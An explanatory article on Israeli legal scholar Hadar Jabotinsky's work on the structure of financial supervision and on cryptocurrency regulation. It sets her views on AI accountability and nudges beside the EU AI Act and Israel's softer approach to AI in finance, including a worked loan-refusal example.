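# Hadar Jabotinsky on regulating artificial intelligence in the financial sector

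## Who is Hadar Jabotinsky, and what has she written on AI and finance?

Hadar Yoana Jabotinsky is an Israeli legal scholar who studies financial regulation. Most of her work concerns how a country should divide the supervision of banks, insurers and markets among public authorities, and how those authorities should handle technologies that don't fit neatly within any of their mandates. She heads the Hadar Jabotinsky Center for Interdisciplinary Research of Financial Markets, Crises and Technology, which she founded in collaboration with Tel Aviv University's law school.

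Jabotinsky worked in banking before she became a researcher. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's profile, *Hadar Jabotinsky*, she was chief legal adviser, board secretary and compliance officer of Euro-Trade Bank, headed the regulation section of Bank Leumi, and worked as legal adviser and compliance officer at HSBC's Israeli branch. A compliance officer makes sure that a firm follows its regulators' rules, so she had experience of working under supervision before she wrote about it. She then took a European doctorate in law and economics, a field that judges legal rules by their incentives, costs and benefits, studying in Hamburg, Bologna and Rotterdam. She later held a postdoctoral position at the Hebrew University's cyber security research centre and taught financial regulation at Haifa and Tel Aviv.

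Searches in English and Hebrew found no text by Jabotinsky devoted to AI in finance. Her articles on AI cover other subjects. *AI in the Courtroom* (2025), written with Michal Lavi, is about automated lawyers and judges. *Co-Authoring with an AI?*, written with Roee Sarel, and *Can ChatGPT and the Like Be Your Co-Authors?*, written with Lavi, discuss AI as a co-author. The University of Haifa's May 2023 conference, *Financial Regulation in the Digital Era*, had a panel on AI in finance, but its programme shows that she spoke in a different session, on the operators of metaverses (shared virtual worlds) as de facto regulators. Readers must therefore infer her approach to AI in finance from her work on two related subjects, the structure of supervision and the regulation of cryptocurrencies.

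Jabotinsky's main work on supervision is her dissertation, *The Structure of Financial Supervision* (2015), in which she asks whether a country should have one financial regulator or several. She defended it at Bologna in December 2014. In *The Federal Structure Of Financial Supervision* (2016), then forthcoming in the *Stanford Journal of Law, Business, and Finance*, she applied part of that argument to US federal regulators. *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies* (2020) appeared in the *Fordham Intellectual Property, Media & Entertainment Law Journal*, after circulating as a working paper since February 2018. She also wrote *Globalize Me* (2023), with Roee Sarel of the University of Hamburg and Israel Klein of Ariel University, on whether and how to regulate the technology behind cryptocurrencies across borders.

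### What supervisors do, and where AI comes in

Financial supervisors do two different jobs. One is prudential supervision, which means overseeing whether financial firms are sound enough to meet their obligations. As Jabotinsky explains it, depositors need this oversight because they cannot judge how stable a bank is or how much risk it takes, and what the bank discloses when they sign does not protect them against what it does afterwards. Each firm also manages its own risks while ignoring its effect on the financial system, so one firm's failure can bring down others that lent to it, a danger economists call systemic risk.

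Conduct supervision is oversight of how firms treat customers and behave in markets. It covers what a firm must disclose, whether it deals fairly, and whether its advisers are competent. It is needed because the seller of a financial product usually knows far more about it than the buyer, and may earn more by recommending an unsuitable one.

Firms now use AI in both jobs. In lending, they use it mainly for credit scoring, which means estimating how likely a borrower is to repay in order to grant, refuse or price a loan. In trading, programs decide what to buy and sell and place the orders much faster than a person could. Economists still disagree about the effects. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) note in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* that studies of real markets have linked algorithmic trading to better prices and to liquidity (the ease of finding someone to trade with),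 while earlier laboratory experiments on price bubbles gave mixed results. The new study let participants control the robots, which the earlier experiments had not done.

The typical AI product in financial advice is the robo-adviser, software that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio with little or no human involvement. According to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), services such as Wealthfront, Betterment and Vanguard Personal Advisor Services make advice available to more people and keep portfolios balanced when investors might neglect them. Some robo-advisers only recommend trades, while others carry them out by default. AI also has uses that customers never see, including risk management and regulatory compliance, according to Hammer (2024) in *Navigating the Neural Network*.

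A single system can concern both prudential and conduct supervisors. If a bank's scoring model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank makes too many bad loans, which concerns the prudential supervisor. If the model also rejects reliable borrowers without good reason, that concerns the conduct supervisor, and fixing one fault may well make the other worse. This overlap is visible in Israel, where six bodies prepared an interim report on AI in the financial sector, according to Barnea Lande's *Call For Public Comment*, a notice from an Israeli law firm. They were the ministries of justice and finance, the competition authority, the securities authority, the authority for capital markets, insurance and savings, and the central bank. Jabotinsky wrote her dissertation on whether having so many authorities helps or hinders.

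### One regulator or several

She began from a puzzle. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 many countries rebuilt their supervisory systems, yet they did not settle on a common design. The United Kingdom had opened the trend towards a single regulator in 1998 and then, after the crisis, split supervision up again. Jabotinsky compared fifteen jurisdictions, using a scheme of four models from the Group of Thirty, a body of central bankers, financiers and economists:

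- Under the institutional model a firm's legal form decides who supervises it. A bank answers to the bank supervisor whatever it sells. Israel and Mexico work this way.
- Under the functional model the type of business decides, so one firm may answer to several regulators. France, Italy and Spain are her examples.
- Under the integrated model one regulator oversees the whole market, as in Germany and Switzerland.
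- Under the "twin peaks" model one authority handles prudential supervision and another handles conduct, which is the British arrangement since the crisis.

More than a third of the fifteen jurisdictions she studied were hybrids. The rise of conglomerates, groups that sell banking, insurance and investments together, had strained the older models. Under the institutional model, a bank and an insurer can offer nearly the same product to the same customers under different supervisors, which gives the firms a reason to move business to wherever the rules are lightest.

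To choose between one regulator and several, she looked first at incentives. She assumed that the heads of regulatory bodies pursue their own interests, and used game theory to predict what two of them would do when their powers overlap and a market failure appears. If they expect to benefit from acting, both act, and firms face duplicate rules. If acting is likely to be unpopular, each hopes the other will deal with the problem. She modelled part of this second case as a game of chicken, in which each does best by leaving the unpopular move to the other, and both do worst if neither acts. The market failure then goes unregulated, which may contribute to a crisis.

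A single regulator removes the duplication because everyone answers to the same manager. To address the gap, she proposed a financial safety net for regulators, such as early retirement, so that an unpopular decision does not ruin the person who makes it. Peers would monitor the regulators to keep them from becoming careless. She also wanted levies on the regulated firms to fund the regulators, so that they would be independent of the state budget. This is in slight tension with her own warning that an industry can capture its regulator, although a compulsory levy presumably gives firms less influence than a voluntary one would.

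Jabotinsky acknowledged that the game theory did not settle the choice, and she favoured separate agencies because of her analysis of how information moves. A regulator has to learn quickly what is happening inside firms. She argued that separate agencies give decision-makers competing versions of events and remove at least one layer of management, and that every layer dilutes the reports that pass through it. The drawback is that staff of separate agencies may seldom meet. She cited an estimate that about 80 per cent of what an organisation knows is in people's heads, 16 per cent in unstructured data and only 4 per cent in organised form, so most of it can be shared only when people talk to each other. She therefore proposed putting all the agencies in one compound and encouraging informal contact, and she criticised the European Union for basing its financial authorities in different countries.

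Some of the evidence for this is thin. The 80 per cent figure comes from a book on information technology in lean manufacturing and business. The claim that Britain's single regulator withstood the crisis no better than the divided American system rests on one measure, debt relative to GDP, and on an article in an undergraduate research journal. Jabotinsky did not test her framework empirically, and she assumed that regulators had already gathered the right information. That assumption matters a lot with AI, because a supervisor who cannot find out how a lending model works has no information to share, however easily supervisors can talk to each other.

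She therefore concluded that having several regulators is better in most cases, because they bring diversity and better information and one may catch another's mistakes. But she thought a country should merge two authorities if they must cooperate very closely. She expected every regulatory model to fail at some point.

The dissertation's argument about responsibility probably matters as much for AI as the question of structure. She insisted that a financial firm's managers and employees must remain responsible for what it does. If detailed, protective rules shift that responsibility to the regulator, she argued, the firm's staff will behave recklessly. She preferred guidelines to strict rules for this reason, and also because firms that follow guidelines will differ from one another, which makes a regulatory mistake less likely to hit all of them at once. She also argued that firms must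 give customers information they can understand, so that customers can monitor what happens to their money. She left the accountability of the regulators themselves for later research.

### Between a currency and a financial product

Her article on cryptocurrencies examines a case that did not fit regulators' categories. It deals mainly with the initial coin offering, in which a start-up raises money by selling new digital tokens to the public. Some tokens work as money, which people use to pay for goods, price them or store value. Others carry further rights and look more like shares or derivatives. Both kinds use nearly the same technology, so regulators cannot use the technology to decide which rules apply.

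Jabotinsky's answer was to sort tokens by what they do. In *The Regulation of Cryptocurrencies*, a post for the Hebrew University, she argued that a token is a security, and securities law applies, if its value depends on the efforts of others. (American courts use a similar phrase to decide what counts as an investment contract.) If its value does not, as with Bitcoin in her view, the authorities need only guard against fraud. Writing for Oxford's law faculty under the same title, Jabotinsky (2018) argued that if banks and insurers became involved with such coins, so that price swings threatened the institutions' stability, regulators should find a way to regulate the coins or, failing that, keep the institutions away from them.

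This comes close to technology neutrality, the principle that a rule applies to an activity whatever technology performs it. Her one exception was for tokens that are securities. She wanted their issuers to also disclose which kind of blockchain they use, who wrote the code, whether they have published it, and what security audits took place before the sale. An ordinary prospectus would not tell investors about the risk most specific to these tokens, which is that someone hacks the token or the exchange that trades it.

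An advantage of the scheme is that it relies mostly on existing law and adds rules only where a specific danger appears. But sorting every new offering individually would be laborious, and she didn't specify in either post which authority should do it. In her dissertation, she predicts that leaving this kind of responsibility unassigned in a country with several regulators leads to either duplicate rules or none.

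It is unclear how far her method would carry over to AI. An authority can classify a token when the issuer sells it. A credit-scoring model, however, is a tool inside a business that already has a supervisor, and a bank may retrain it every few months. Much of the classification would then be unnecessary, and her approach would be reduced to the existing lending rules, some added disclosure about the model, and stronger intervention if many institutions came to depend on it. This is an extrapolation that she has not made in print.

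In later work, Jabotinsky, Sarel and Klein examined how to regulate distributed ledger technology, a way for many parties to keep a shared database. The technology is global and so hard for a national regulator to control. The three compared centralised regulation, decentralised regulation and international standards. In a post on the article, *How to Move from Local to Global Regulation of Crypto-Assets* (2022), they distinguished "off-chain" measures, such as guidelines, from "on-chain" ones, which change the code, for example to let users vote on new rules or to enforce a rule automatically. They expected an effective system to need both, because enforcement across borders is so difficult.

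In her dissertation, Jabotinsky had approached the same difficulty without any code. She favoured international recommendations over binding law, with pressure on states that ignored them, and took the rules against money laundering as her model. One sanction she had in mind was for compliant states to refuse to trade with the others. She would have let an industry set its own standard where it could produce an adequate one.

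## What problems does she see in AI that makes or shapes decisions?

Jabotinsky developed her views on automated decisions in articles about legal writing and courts. Her examples are a lawyer who trusted a chatbot and an editor choosing between manuscripts. The examples of borrowers refused loans and trading programs running out of control come from other writers. Two of her concerns apply fairly well to finance: it is unclear who is responsible for an opaque system's mistakes, and the people who rely on the system struggle to check it.

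### Who answers for a loss

Accountability means that an identifiable person or firm must answer for a decision and bear its consequences. *Co-Authoring with an AI?* (Jabotinsky and Sarel, 2024) discusses how major academic publishers have generally refused to accept ChatGPT as a co-author, on the grounds that a chatbot is not a person and cannot answer for what it produces. That leaves the people who use it responsible. The article gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined the lawyer $5,000. Jabotinsky and her co-authors likewise disclosed where they had used ChatGPT in their own articles and took ultimate responsibility for the text.

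In *Can ChatGPT and the Like Be Your Co-Authors?*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2024) asked who should be responsible when an AI system causes damage, and how the law will deal with the "accountability gap" that opaque systems create. They also discussed giving algorithms legal personality. Legal personality for a lending model would help an injured customer only if the model had money to pay damages.

An AI system is a black box when people cannot readily follow how it gets from input to output. This opacity comes from how developers build these systems. Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, explain that programmers give a learning algorithm a goal but no method. The algorithm finds its own method by trial and error on the data, so even the people who wrote it often cannot tell how it reached a given result.

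One firm may build a credit scoring model and another use it. Upstart, an American company, offers banks a model that uses 1,500 variables and that each lender can adjust to its own credit policy. Suppose the model underrates people who move house often, and a bank rejects good borrowers as a result. Under the rule in *Mata*, the bank is responsible because it chose to use the model and refused the loans. This fits the view in Jabotinsky's dissertation that a financial firm's managers and employees must stay responsible for what the firm does.

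But a bank cannot check whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, whereas the lawyer in *Mata* could have looked up the cases. A white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, makes the related point that a lender using a black-box score has limited means of telling whether the score is wrong, or of correcting or overriding it. The rule therefore puts responsibility on a firm that is badly placed to exercise it, while the developer, who knows more about the model, may never deal with the borrower.

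Trading programs raise a different problem because, according to Fletcher and Le, American securities law generally requires proof of deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. If a program teaches itself a strategy that amounts to market manipulation, a regulator may be unable to prove that its programmer intended this or was reckless about it. The gap Jabotinsky describes is mostly about finding the responsible person, whereas here the people who wrote and ran the program may escape liability even if everyone knows who they are. Fletcher and Le consider only what regulators can do, not lawsuits by third parties, so they leave open who would compensate an injured investor.

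### What customers, firms and supervisors can learn

Jabotinsky's firmest demand on transparency is that people disclose their use of AI. She and Lavi concluded that writers should have to reveal a chatbot's help even if the chatbot is not an author. She and Sarel asked whether editors could still trust what authors sent them, and found that law reviews had no guidelines on the matter.

In finance, a rejected applicant who learns that an algorithm assessed the application still doesn't know why it failed. The applicant needs explainability, the degree to which someone can explain a system's workings or one of its decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to know why a lender refused them. Fletcher and Le warn that this requirement may be hard to meet with scoring models, because a refusal may have no single reason behind it. Upstart's software writes the required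 notices automatically, but a notice can meet the formal requirements without giving the customer anything to contest.

Fletcher and Le describe lending models that draw on education, rent payments, how long people stay at an address, online shopping and social media. Such data can help people with no credit history, many of them from minorities, get a loan. But it can also produce proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking fact predicts repayment partly because it correlates with a protected trait such as race. A lender that never collects data on race may discriminate this way without noticing.

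A supervisor who reads refusal notices one at a time is unlikely to notice that most of the refusals went to one ethnic group. Each of a thousand notices might truthfully mention a short time at the current address, and the pattern would appear only across all of them. SAFE argues in a policy letter that supervisors need a view of the whole system, which notices to individuals cannot provide. Developers, meanwhile, want to protect their trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the model. Jabotinsky's disclosure duty doesn't resolve any of this, but it is a sensible precondition, since a customer who doesn't know that a model was involved is unlikely to ask how it works.

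Jabotinsky's discussion of conflicts of interest is probably more useful for finance. She and Sarel observed that an algorithm has no interests of its own, but its creators might. After early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported bizarre answers, Microsoft seems to have made it end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. They worried that a company could likewise keep a chatbot from answering ethical questions truthfully when the truth would make the company look bad.

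A firm that earns more on its own funds could adjust its robo-adviser to favour them, and the customer would see only the recommended portfolio. In *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff writing in their own names, Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) stress that software dealing with clients has to respect the adviser's fiduciary position, which generally means putting the client's interests first. They also report that international securities regulators are concerned about conflicts of interest at neo-brokers, which serve customers only through an app or website. One recommendation was that countries address how non-commission income affects the way these brokers carry out orders. The assets that robo-advisers manage are growing quickly and are projected to exceed $2 trillion by 2028.

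### Whether supervisors can check the systems

Jabotinsky writes little about financial supervisors in her articles on AI. The closest example she discusses is law review editors, who receive many submissions at once in a standard format and might be tempted to let ChatGPT compare them. Jabotinsky and Sarel argued that inaccurate comparisons could bias what gets published. They cited an unpublished paper in which Jabotinsky and Eyal Sagi argue that people's tendency to trust algorithms blindly may worsen such bias.

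They also tested ChatGPT themselves in December 2022, a few days after its release. They asked it a series of questions on AI and ethics and had it turn the answers into an article. The answers were relevant, but some references did not exist. ChatGPT had attributed plausible titles to researchers who had never written together and listed them as published in real journals. It also missed the European Union's proposed AI rules, because its training data stopped in 2021. The test covered only the first public version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes. A concern more likely to last is that even editors who catch every fake citation have to spend more time looking for them.

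In her dissertation, Jabotinsky assumed that regulators had already gathered the right information, but Fletcher and Le give reasons to doubt that they can. Prudential supervisors can ask for a model's source code and an explanation of its results, or examine how well it performs. Access to the code helps them run targeted tests on particular inputs, but even simple programs are hard to read, and in a learning system much of what matters is what the model has learned from the data. When Fletcher and Le were writing, American regulators had issued guidance to firms without demanding source code or setting specific standards for developers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the federal banking regulators had also formally requested information on how financial institutions used AI, so they were still collecting fairly basic facts.

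Banks use AI to measure their own risks, and supervisors use those measurements to decide how closely to watch a bank. If a model's training data didn't include conditions like the present ones, it may underestimate the danger, and both the bank and its supervisor will then be too relaxed.

Expertise varies widely between countries. Lim and colleagues found that authorities' own use of AI depends heavily on their resources, and warned that crowdfunding (raising money from many small investors online) could grow faster than regulators in emerging markets can adapt. Some authorities now use AI to check data and detect unusual trading. Jabotinsky and Sagi's worry about blind trust applies to them, because an official who relies on software to flag suspicious trades may stop looking at the trades it doesn't flag.

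### Why she would not let AI replace judges

Jabotinsky makes her fullest argument for a limit on AI in *AI in the Courtroom*, written with Lavi, which is about courts and the legal profession. They describe software that sorts documents, does due diligence, predicts judgments and helps judges assess risk at sentencing, and they expect automation to make legal services cheaper and courts more accessible. They also discuss five concerns from the legal literature: safety and accuracy, transparency, accountability, nondiscrimination, and privacy. They think safeguards can reduce these "to some degree".

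All five problems have counterparts in a bank. On privacy, for instance, Fletcher and Le point out that large data sets give a firm a competitive advantage, so it has reason to collect as much data as it can, sometimes by legally doubtful means.

The two authors nevertheless conclude that some uses are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Their main example is replacing litigators and judges. Better software would not resolve this objection, which doesn't depend on the software making mistakes. They argue that law has to change with the times, and that a system that decides only from past data holds it back. They also argue that automated judgment in state courts damages the legitimacy of the legal system and the rule of law, and that it treats the parties as means rather than ends, which reduces their autonomy and undermines their dignity.

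The reasons based on legitimacy and the rule of law depend on the nature of courts. A court exercises state power over people who often have no choice about being there, and its rulings help make the law for everyone else. Flórez Rojas (2025) argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* that legal legitimacy depends on decisions being normatively correct and on the social acceptance that comes from trust. A bank also needs trust, but mainly that it will look after people's money. It must obey the law when it refuses a loan, but it does not act on behalf of the state, and the applicant can try another lender.

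The argument about past data also applies to finance, but in a different form. Jabotinsky and Lavi object that a court tied to old judgments cannot develop the law, even if the software predicts those judgments perfectly. In finance, the problem is that the predictions themselves go wrong. Fletcher and Le call market behaviour "non-stationary", meaning that patterns from one period may not hold in the next. A bank can measure the resulting losses and retrain its model, so this is a reason for testing and caution, but hardly for a ban.

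Her concern about dignity is the hardest to apply to lending. Someone refused a mortgage because they statistically resemble people who defaulted might well feel treated as a means to an end. But lenders judged applicants by credit scores and debt ratios long before they used AI, and an argument that condemned all of that would be too broad. Her reasons would apply much more strongly to a financial regulator that let software impose fines or withdraw licences, because a regulator, like a court, acts for the state. She has not made that argument herself.

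### Risks to the market as a whole

The five concerns each involve a single decision and the person it affects. Fletcher and Le add a danger that arises only when many systems act together. Similar algorithms reading similar information may reach the same conclusion and all sell at once. Algorithms with different designs can also do this if they use one another's results without checking whether they are sound. Each fall in price then prompts more selling. Fletcher and Le compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when software-driven selling pushed the American stock market down nearly a thousand points, which it regained within roughly an hour. That episode is better evidence about the speed of automated trading than about systems that learn.

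Lim and colleagues share the concern about volatility and also worry about concentration. A few important institutions may come to rely on the same systems, and a single large bank might use AI for advice, asset management and trading together. They also cite earlier IMF work on the risk that firms' risk assessments and credit decisions will become more alike.

It is uncertain how far this has gone. In a 2024 survey of 150 asset managers that they cite, 40 per cent used AI to analyse large data sets, but only a quarter used it in making investment decisions. Algorithms account for an estimated 30 per cent or more of share trading in every region covered, though many of those programs follow fixed rules and do not learn.

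Jabotinsky's earlier work is more helpful here than her articles on AI. In it, she preferred guidelines to strict rules partly because guidelines let firms differ from one another. If most banks buy their scoring model from the same supplier, they lose that variety however loose the guidelines are. A borrower whom the model wrongly rejects will then get the same answer at the next bank, so the freedom to go elsewhere, a major difference between dealing with a lender and dealing with a court, will help very little.

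## What should financial regulators do, and how do her proposals compare with the rules adopted?

The closest Jabotinsky has come to advising regulators on AI in finance is a 2020 proposal about new technologies in general, written with Nissim Cohen, a public administration scholar at the University of Haifa. They argued that regulators who don't yet understand a technology should try nudges before resorting to strict rules. Following Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, they defined a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that alters people's behavior predictably, without forbidding any option or changing financial incentives much. AI appears only in a list of disruptive products, next to blockchain and automated cars, and not in any of the proposal's worked examples.

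### Nudges before rules

In *Nudge Regulation and Innovation Policy*, Cohen and Jabotinsky argued that regulators may have too little information in a technology's early years to weigh its costs against its benefits. Strict rules may then eliminate a useful product before its market matures, and they can infringe entrepreneurs' right to run a business. They may also fail to protect consumers because the regulator has misunderstood the harm. Cohen and Jabotinsky therefore ranked nudges above most other tools.

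In a post for Columbia Law School's blog, *How Nudges Can Help Regulate New Technologies* (2020), they added that the industry always knows more than its regulators. They conceded that a regulator would still rely partly on gut instinct to choose the direction of a nudge. But people can ignore a bad nudge, and their reaction soon reveals the mistake.

Their fullest financial example is peer-to-peer lending, where people lend to one another through an online platform. The proposal is meant to address a lack of information on both sides of the loan. Lenders would get each borrower's credit history, and borrowers would learn the interest rate, the number of payments and the platform's other fees. In an earlier version for Oxford's law faculty, *Using Nudges to Regulate New Technologies* (2020), they also suggested a comparison with bank fees. The platform would have to give notice before it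 changed its terms and let users who disagreed leave easily, as credit card customers in the United States already can. They didn't say which authority would enforce these rules.

A second measure is a default contract between the firm and its customers, which the regulator would draft when a new technology-based financial product appears. Both sides could depart from it, but studies suggest that people do so only after careful thought. The aim is presumably to protect customers who would otherwise sign whatever the firm's lawyers had written. Regulators could also warn people directly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission once advertised a fake token sale called HoweyCoin, and anyone who tried to invest was sent to a page explaining the signs of fraud.

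Jabotinsky's one recent proposal on AI that touches financial regulation concerns copyright. In 2025 an American court held, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training a language model on books could be fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Jabotinsky and Lavi, in *The Governance Implications of an Important Case About AI and Fair Use* (2025), concluded that boards should assess their legal exposure from training data and write policies on what data their systems take in. Listed companies might also have to disclose such risks in their securities filings, which would involve the securities regulator. A bank that builds its own language model would have to consider these risks, but the proposal does not protect the bank's borrowers.

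The nudge proposal has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, a disclosure duty is a nudge only for the customer. For the platform it is an order, and someone has to check that the platform obeys, so the regulator still needs much of the knowledge that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The second, more serious weakness is that nudges work on people who have a choice, and their reactions correct the regulator's mistakes only if they can tell when something has gone wrong. A borrower comparing two loans may meet both conditions, but an applicant rejected by a model has nothing to choose between and usually can't tell whether the model was wrong.

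### What the EU AI Act asks of banks and insurers

The European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which divides AI systems into four levels of risk. Most of its duties fall on high-risk systems, meaning those put to uses the Act lists. Two of these uses are financial: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not cover assessing the creditworthiness of companies, nor does it cover robo-advisers or trading programs, which stay mainly under the EU's investment rules.

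The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a credit scoring model must manage the model's risks throughout its life, check that the training data are suitable, document how the model works, build in automatic record-keeping, and design the model so that a person can oversee it. The provider then assesses for itself whether the model complies and registers it in an EU database.

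A bank that deploys the model has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, watch how it performs and keep its records for at least six months. Before first using the model, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

Much of this resembles what banking law already requires, and the legislators tried not to make banks do the work twice. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law also satisfies several of the Act's requirements, including the deployer's duty to monitor the system and most of the provider's duty to run a quality management system. The bank's supervisor normally also enforces the Act against it. This gives prudential supervisors a task involving individual rights, which may be new to them.

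These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, mainly because the technical standards that firms would follow were not ready.

Jabotinsky's published summaries of her work give no opinion on the Act. In the abstract of *AI in the Courtroom*, she and Lavi say they review existing initiatives to govern AI, but they don't judge any of them. She and Cohen made the nudge proposal before the Commission drafted the Act. They were worried about premature rules, so their reasoning would favour the delay. It would fit less well with a law that lists high-risk uses in advance.

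### Israel's softer approach

Israel's approach is much closer to hers. The Bank of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025) is the final report of the six-body team. The team wanted to encourage AI in finance and to regulate only where circumstances justify it, using soft and flexible tools for now. One of its reasons was that recent policy papers on AI had already lost relevance as language models advanced. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, which had commented on the interim draft, notes that the team aimed to avoid barriers that exist only in Israel.

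Israeli banks have been slow to adopt AI. They were making their first experiments in 2024 and 2025, according to *Use of AI*, part of the Bank of Israel's survey of the banking system for 2025. This slow adoption supports light regulation, but it also means that the team had few domestic failures to learn from.

The team proposed two risk levels, low-to-medium and high. Firms would classify their own systems based on the risk to customers, the public and themselves, and a regulator could later overrule them. This lets the party with the most to gain from a low rating make the first decision. The EU legislators avoided that problem for credit scoring by listing it as high-risk.

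On explainability, the team distinguished between explaining a system in general and explaining a single decision. It thought a firm must understand how its system works and where its limits lie, but need not explain every decision, because it feared that such a duty would keep advanced AI out of finance altogether. It said regulators should consider requiring individual explanations where the law already requires reasons, where the decision matters greatly to the customer, and where AI played a large part in it. The team wanted regulators to focus on decisions that go against the customer, since few people ask why a bank approved their loan.

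Even then, the firm might not have to explain an individual decision if it closely monitored the system's results or offered the customer an alternative service, and a partial explanation would sometimes be enough. Similarly, a person would have to take part in real time only when the decision is high-risk and matters to the individual, the AI plays a significant role, and nothing else compensates for the lack of human involvement. For other decisions, a person could get involved when the customer appeals.

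A firm should tell customers that it is using AI, at least while the technology is new and they can still choose a service without it. The wording must be neutral. Jabotinsky and Cohen would probably have gone further and asked which wording leads customers to choose well, because they see the way information is presented as the regulator's main tool.

The team's firmest position was that responsibility stays with the supervised firm. A bank may negotiate compensation from its supplier, but it still answers to the customer and, as a rule, may not disclaim or limit that responsibility. Its board remains responsible overall. Jabotinsky takes the same position on responsibility in her dissertation.

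The team proposed little beyond further monitoring to address dangers to the market as a whole. It shared the IMF staff's worries about similar models and dominant suppliers, but it saw limited AI adoption in Israel and no concrete measures abroad to copy.

Most of the report consists of recommendations that regulators can choose to adopt, but Israeli banks are already subject to one binding rule. The Bank of Israel's *Management of Model Risk* (2024), a directive for banks and payment service providers, requires sound governance and independent validation of models, explicitly including AI. Firms had to comply by 21 August 2025, with later stages for some existing models. The directive addresses whether models are reliable, so it doesn't directly help rejected applicants.

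### A bank refuses a loan on a vendor's score

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 consumer loan. The bank buys credit scores from a vendor whose model lowers her score because she has moved house three times in two years. The bank refuses the loan.

If the bank is in the EU, it is responsible for the refusal. The vendor is the provider and will be responsible for the model's design, data and documentation once the high-risk duties apply. The bank takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the model or substantially alters it in a way the vendor had not planned for. If it only adjusts settings the vendor built in for that purpose, it would normally remain a deployer.

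From December 2027, the AI Act will require the bank to tell the loan applicant that it used a high-risk system. She will also be able to demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, the bank must tell her if it relied on automated processing, and she can ask for an explanation and have a person review the decision. Data protection law may also apply to the vendor. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

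The financial supervisor could examine the bank, whichever body enforces the AI Act could examine the vendor, and the data protection authority could examine the use of her information. Jabotinsky warned about this kind of overlap in her dissertation.

In Israel the bank would also be accountable to the applicant. The team proposed treating AI from an outside supplier as outsourcing, which Israeli regulators already allow as long as the firm keeps all its legal duties. The Bank of Israel's Banking Supervision Department would supervise the bank but have no direct authority over the supplier, though the team thought regulators might one day consider whether the developer is itself regulated.

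It is less certain what she would learn. The bank should tell her that it used AI. The team cites a loan refusal as a decision that may call for an individual explanation, but the bank could argue that letting her appeal to a loan officer makes up for not giving one. It would not have to explain at all if the model only assisted an employee who made the decision. That exception leaves room for the blind trust in algorithms that Jabotinsky and Sagi describe, since the employee may approve every recommendation in a few seconds. The *SCHUFA* ruling handles this better because its test is how heavily the lender relies on the score.

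Two of the team's other recommendations could help her more than an explanation would. Lenders would test a system's results for unequal treatment of similar customers. In high-risk decisions, a system's inferences about a person would also have to be acceptable, relevant and reliable. She could then argue that three moves in two years are weak evidence of whether she repays her debts. Plato-Shinar and Perel likewise warn in *AI in Consumer Credit Underwriting* that automated credit decisions can contain errors that harm the customer.

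Jabotinsky's documented proposals would change little here. Disclosure of rates and fees helps people who receive an offer, and a default contract matters only once there is a contract. A regulator could extend her idea to the agreement between the bank and the vendor, with default terms that let the bank inspect the model and get reasons for each score. That would address the bank's weak position, but she has not proposed it.

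### Managers, licences and investment rules

Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) rely mainly on human responsibility to address the black-box problem and systems that operate outside human supervision. If a named manager is personally responsible for a system, the firm can't excuse a bad result by saying that nobody understood it. Jabotinsky takes a similar approach in her dissertation, but her nudges mostly target customers.

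A manager may be unable to foresee what a learning system will do. Punishing her for it could make her a scapegoat or lead managers to refuse useful systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* reviews such responsibility schemes before offering a different proposal. The chapter also discusses whether AI creates new risks in finance or only enlarges old ones. If the risks are mostly old, this problem is smaller, because bank managers already answer for activities they don't understand in every detail. A regulator can judge them on whether they tested the system, set limits and could switch it off.

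Licensing robo-advisers would let regulators check them before they are sold to customers. One program may advise many thousands of people, so a single examination could protect all of them, at a much lower cost per customer than examining human advisers. But a licence certifies only the version examined, and the firm may update the software the following week. Existing licences are also designed for human advisers. The Israeli team reported the argument that a firm without one may breach its licence, because software can't fulfil a duty of loyalty or show professional competence. Regulators could address both problems by licensing the firm, holding it to the duty of loyalty, and examining the program again after any important change. They would need technical staff to do this, and Cohen and Jabotinsky turned to nudges because of a shortage of expertise.

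A third option is to revise the EU's investment rules, which are largely technology-neutral. For example, a firm must recommend suitable investments whether a person or a program gives the advice. The case for revision is clearest where a rule depends on human intent, because programs can learn to manipulate a market without anyone intending it. However, rules written for a particular technology become outdated quickly, and firms may redesign or relabel their products to avoid them.

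Neutrality can have exceptions, however. EU law already has special requirements for algorithmic trading, including testing and a means of cancelling orders in an emergency. The Israeli team also endorsed neutrality except where a technology justifies special treatment. Jabotinsky's scheme for cryptocurrencies similarly applies existing law and adds disclosures about the code. Of the three options, a limited revision of this kind fits her work best.

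### Reception

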